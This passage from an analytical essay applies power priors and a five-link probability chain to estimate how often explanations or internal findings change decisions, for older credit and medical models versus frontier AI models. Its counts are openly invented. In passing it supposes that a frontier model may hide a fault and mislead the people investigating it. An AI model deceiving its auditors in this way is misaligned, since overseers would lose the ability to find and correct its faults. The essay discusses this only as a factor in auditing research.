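Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a causal diagram, with a marker on every mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming the mechanism is the same in both, and researchers need outside knowledge to justify that assumption. If every mechanism has a marker, no experimental result carries over.

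### Counting old cases at a discount

When a forecaster has some new cases but not many, the older ones can count for less than their full number. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a standard way to do this, the power prior:

π(θ | *D*₀, *a*) ∝ *L*(θ | *D*₀)ᵃ π₀(θ)

The unknown rate is θ, and π₀ describes what the forecaster believed about it before seeing any data. *L* is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible rate fits the old data *D*₀. The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the forecaster ignores the old data, to 1, where the old data count in full.

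The choice of weight can decide the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders, using an earlier trial of 823 other patients as the old data. When the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.02, the 95 percent interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57, where a negative number means that the drug helped. At an average weight of 0.53, the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01. That weight was the highest of the five they reported, and the only one at which the result clearly favoured the drug. They advise analysts to try several weights.

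For yes-or-no outcomes the calculation is simple. As *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows, the analyst multiplies the old counts by *a* and adds them to the prior. Suppose that explanations changed 4 decisions in 40 older uses, and that internal findings changed 3 in 10 frontier uses. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at first, has the same effect as adding one changed and one unchanged decision:

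estimate = (1 + 4*a* + 3) ÷ (2 + 40*a* + 10)

| Weight on the older uses | Estimated frontier rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5 points |
| 0.25 | 23% | 9 points |
| 0 | 33% | 13 points |

These counts are invented, so the percentages don't estimate real rates. The example shows that the old data make the forecast more precise but also pull it towards the older rate. If the settings are very different, the added precision doesn't justify that shift.

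Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions:

*a*\* = *d* ÷ (2*N*₀*D* + *d*)

*N*₀ is the number of old cases, and *d* is the number of unknown quantities, which is one for a single rate. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the old and new probabilities are. If the true rates were 10 and 30 percent, *D* would be about 0.12 and the best weight about 0.10, so 40 old cases would be worth about four new ones. Even 4,000 old cases would be worth only about four. If the true rates were 10 and 15 percent, the 40 old cases would be worth about 21 new ones.

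The formula is only rough for counts this small, and it requires the forecaster to know how different the settings are. Reznik shows that a rough estimate of the difference is usually enough, since even doubling the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse. But giving full weight to a large, unsuitable data set can make predictions far worse than using no old data.

Nobody has real counts to put into these formulas. Banks seldom publish their validation reports, and laboratories choose which audits to describe. People also disagree about what counts as one use, since a year of lending can be counted as a million notices or as a hundred models.

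Selective publication could affect the estimate more than the choice of weight does. Suppose a laboratory ran 30 audits, three of which changed a decision, and published those three and only seven of the others. Outsiders would see a rate of 3 in 10. If all 30 were published, the estimate would lie between 11 and 13 percent whatever weight the credit and medical record received, because the laboratory's rate would match the rate in that record.

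### Five links between a finding and a decision

According to *From priors to performance* (2026), the power prior discounts a data set as a whole. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) lists later variants, some of which borrow only part of the old information. Partial borrowing would suit this comparison better, because the credit and medical record may be a good guide to whether findings are faithful but a poor guide to whether readers can act on them.

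Five things have to happen for an explanation to change a decision by exposing a fault. The table gives an invented probability for each, assuming that those above it have already happened.

| Link | Credit and medicine | Frontier models | Differences that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone produces a finding | 0.95 | 0.5 | Model size, legal compulsion |
| The finding is faithful to the model | 0.6 | 0.4 | Model size, adversarial pressure |
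| It reveals a fault the reader didn't know about | 0.1 | 0.3 | Kind of fault, adversarial pressure |
| The reader has authority to act | 0.3 | 0.8 | Who decides |
| The reader acts because of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | Who decides, legal compulsion |
| All five | 0.9% | 2.4% | |

A lender can list reasons for almost any refusal, and the law largely requires it to. Researchers often get nothing usable from a frontier model, and what they do get is harder to check. With these values, frontier research is less likely to produce a finding, and the finding is less likely to be faithful, which together cut the frontier result to about a third of the older one. But a frontier finding is more likely to reveal a fault and to reach someone with authority, which then multiplies the result by eight. Adversarial pressure appears twice because a model that hides a fault may mislead its investigators, but also leaves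 them fewer other ways to discover it.

A single discount would hide both these opposite effects and which value most needs measuring. Because the values are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the most important is the one whose plausible range has the largest ratio of top to bottom. The next table varies one frontier value at a time, again over invented ranges.

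| Link | Range | Frontier result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone produces a finding | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.4% to 3.4% |
| The finding is faithful | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.2% to 3.6% |
| It reveals an unknown fault | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.4% to 4.8% |
| The reader has authority | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| The reader acts | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.0% to 3.8% |

The result depends most on the chance of revealing an unknown fault. This chance has the widest range because nobody knows how many new frontier models have a serious hidden fault, and tools that find planted faults may miss natural ones. If the chance were 0.1, as in the older setting, the frontier result would be 0.8 percent and its advantage over the older setting would disappear.

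Authority matters least here because a laboratory can almost certainly retrain its own model. It is less certain that people will act, especially before a release. An executive who delays a model gives up income, so a probability of action near 0.2 may be more realistic for release decisions, which would make the result about 1 percent.

### Whether this can produce any answer

A sceptic could object that the five-link calculation gives a forecaster too much freedom. Raising every frontier value by a fifth increases the result from 2.4 to 6.0 percent, and lowering every value by a fifth reduces it to 0.8 percent. A forecaster who is slightly too hopeful about one link may well be too hopeful about all of them. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that estimates made by multiplication are especially sensitive to such correlated errors.

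In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and advises people never to reason this way. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at 2 percent overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

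Yudkowsky blames three common mistakes. Forecasters don't adjust later probabilities enough for the surprising fact that the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the last mistake with a claim whose true probability is 0.9. If someone splits it into 24 conditions and gives each a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.29. The conditions would need an average probability of about 0.996 for the product to be 0.9.

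Two of these mistakes could easily affect the five-link calculation. A laboratory that had found faithful evidence of a hidden objective would be in an alarming and unusual position, so it might act much more often than half the time. The chain also leaves out other ways a decision can change. An unfaithful explanation can change a decision, as it did when citations for wrong answers swayed physicians. An internal finding can also change how far developers trust a test without revealing a fault in the model, as happened in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. The true rates in both settings could therefore be higher than the products.

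These are reasons to estimate the links carefully, but multiplying them is still valid. The probability that several things all happen equals the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes the earlier things have happened. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who had recalled in another discussion that its top forecasters used this method all the time.

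The experimental evidence on multiplying separate estimates is mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that the method improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people, and the method again helped with extreme and uncertain values. The rate of changed decisions is also uncertain, but success at estimating quantities may not carry over to the probability of an event. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* names several forecasters who multiply probabilities and several critics who think the practice reliably makes events look too unlikely.

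The 2.4 percent therefore deserves no confidence as a forecast, but the five links help in deciding which parts of the older record to reuse. An engineer debugging a credit model has authority over it and often starts from a sign that something is wrong, much like a laboratory researcher investigating an odd reply. A refused applicant has no authority over the model and receives the notice after the decision. If the older setting had the frontier's values for revealing a fault and for authority, its result would rise from 0.9 to 6.8 percent, well above the frontier's 2.4 percent. On these numbers, a forecast for frontier models would be too optimistic if it were based on engineers' experience with explainable AI, and too pessimistic if it were based on notices to applicants.

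Ibrahim and Chen allow a separate weight for each set of old data, which makes it possible to use this distinction. Suppose that 30 of the 40 invented older uses were notices to applicants, none of which changed a decision, and that the other ten were debugging sessions, four of which did. A forecaster interested in development decisions might give the notices a weight of 0 and the debugging sessions a weight of 0.5:

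(1 + 0.5 × 4 + 3) ÷ (2 + 0.5 × 10 + 10) = 35%

With a weight of 0.25 on all 40 cases, the estimate was 23 percent. The same old data now raise the forecast slightly above the 33 percent that the frontier cases give alone. A forecaster could abuse the freedom to choose weights by discarding cases with unwelcome results. The weights should therefore depend on who read the explanation and what that person could change, and the forecaster should set them before looking at the outcomes.

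For development decisions, the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues deserve more weight than adverse action notices, even though they include no count of repairs. The clinical trials deserve the most weight when a reviewer at a laboratory must judge a single flagged conversation. Bank validators are the closest match for release decisions, but how much weight their record gets makes no difference yet, since nobody has published how many models validators rejected because of an explanation.
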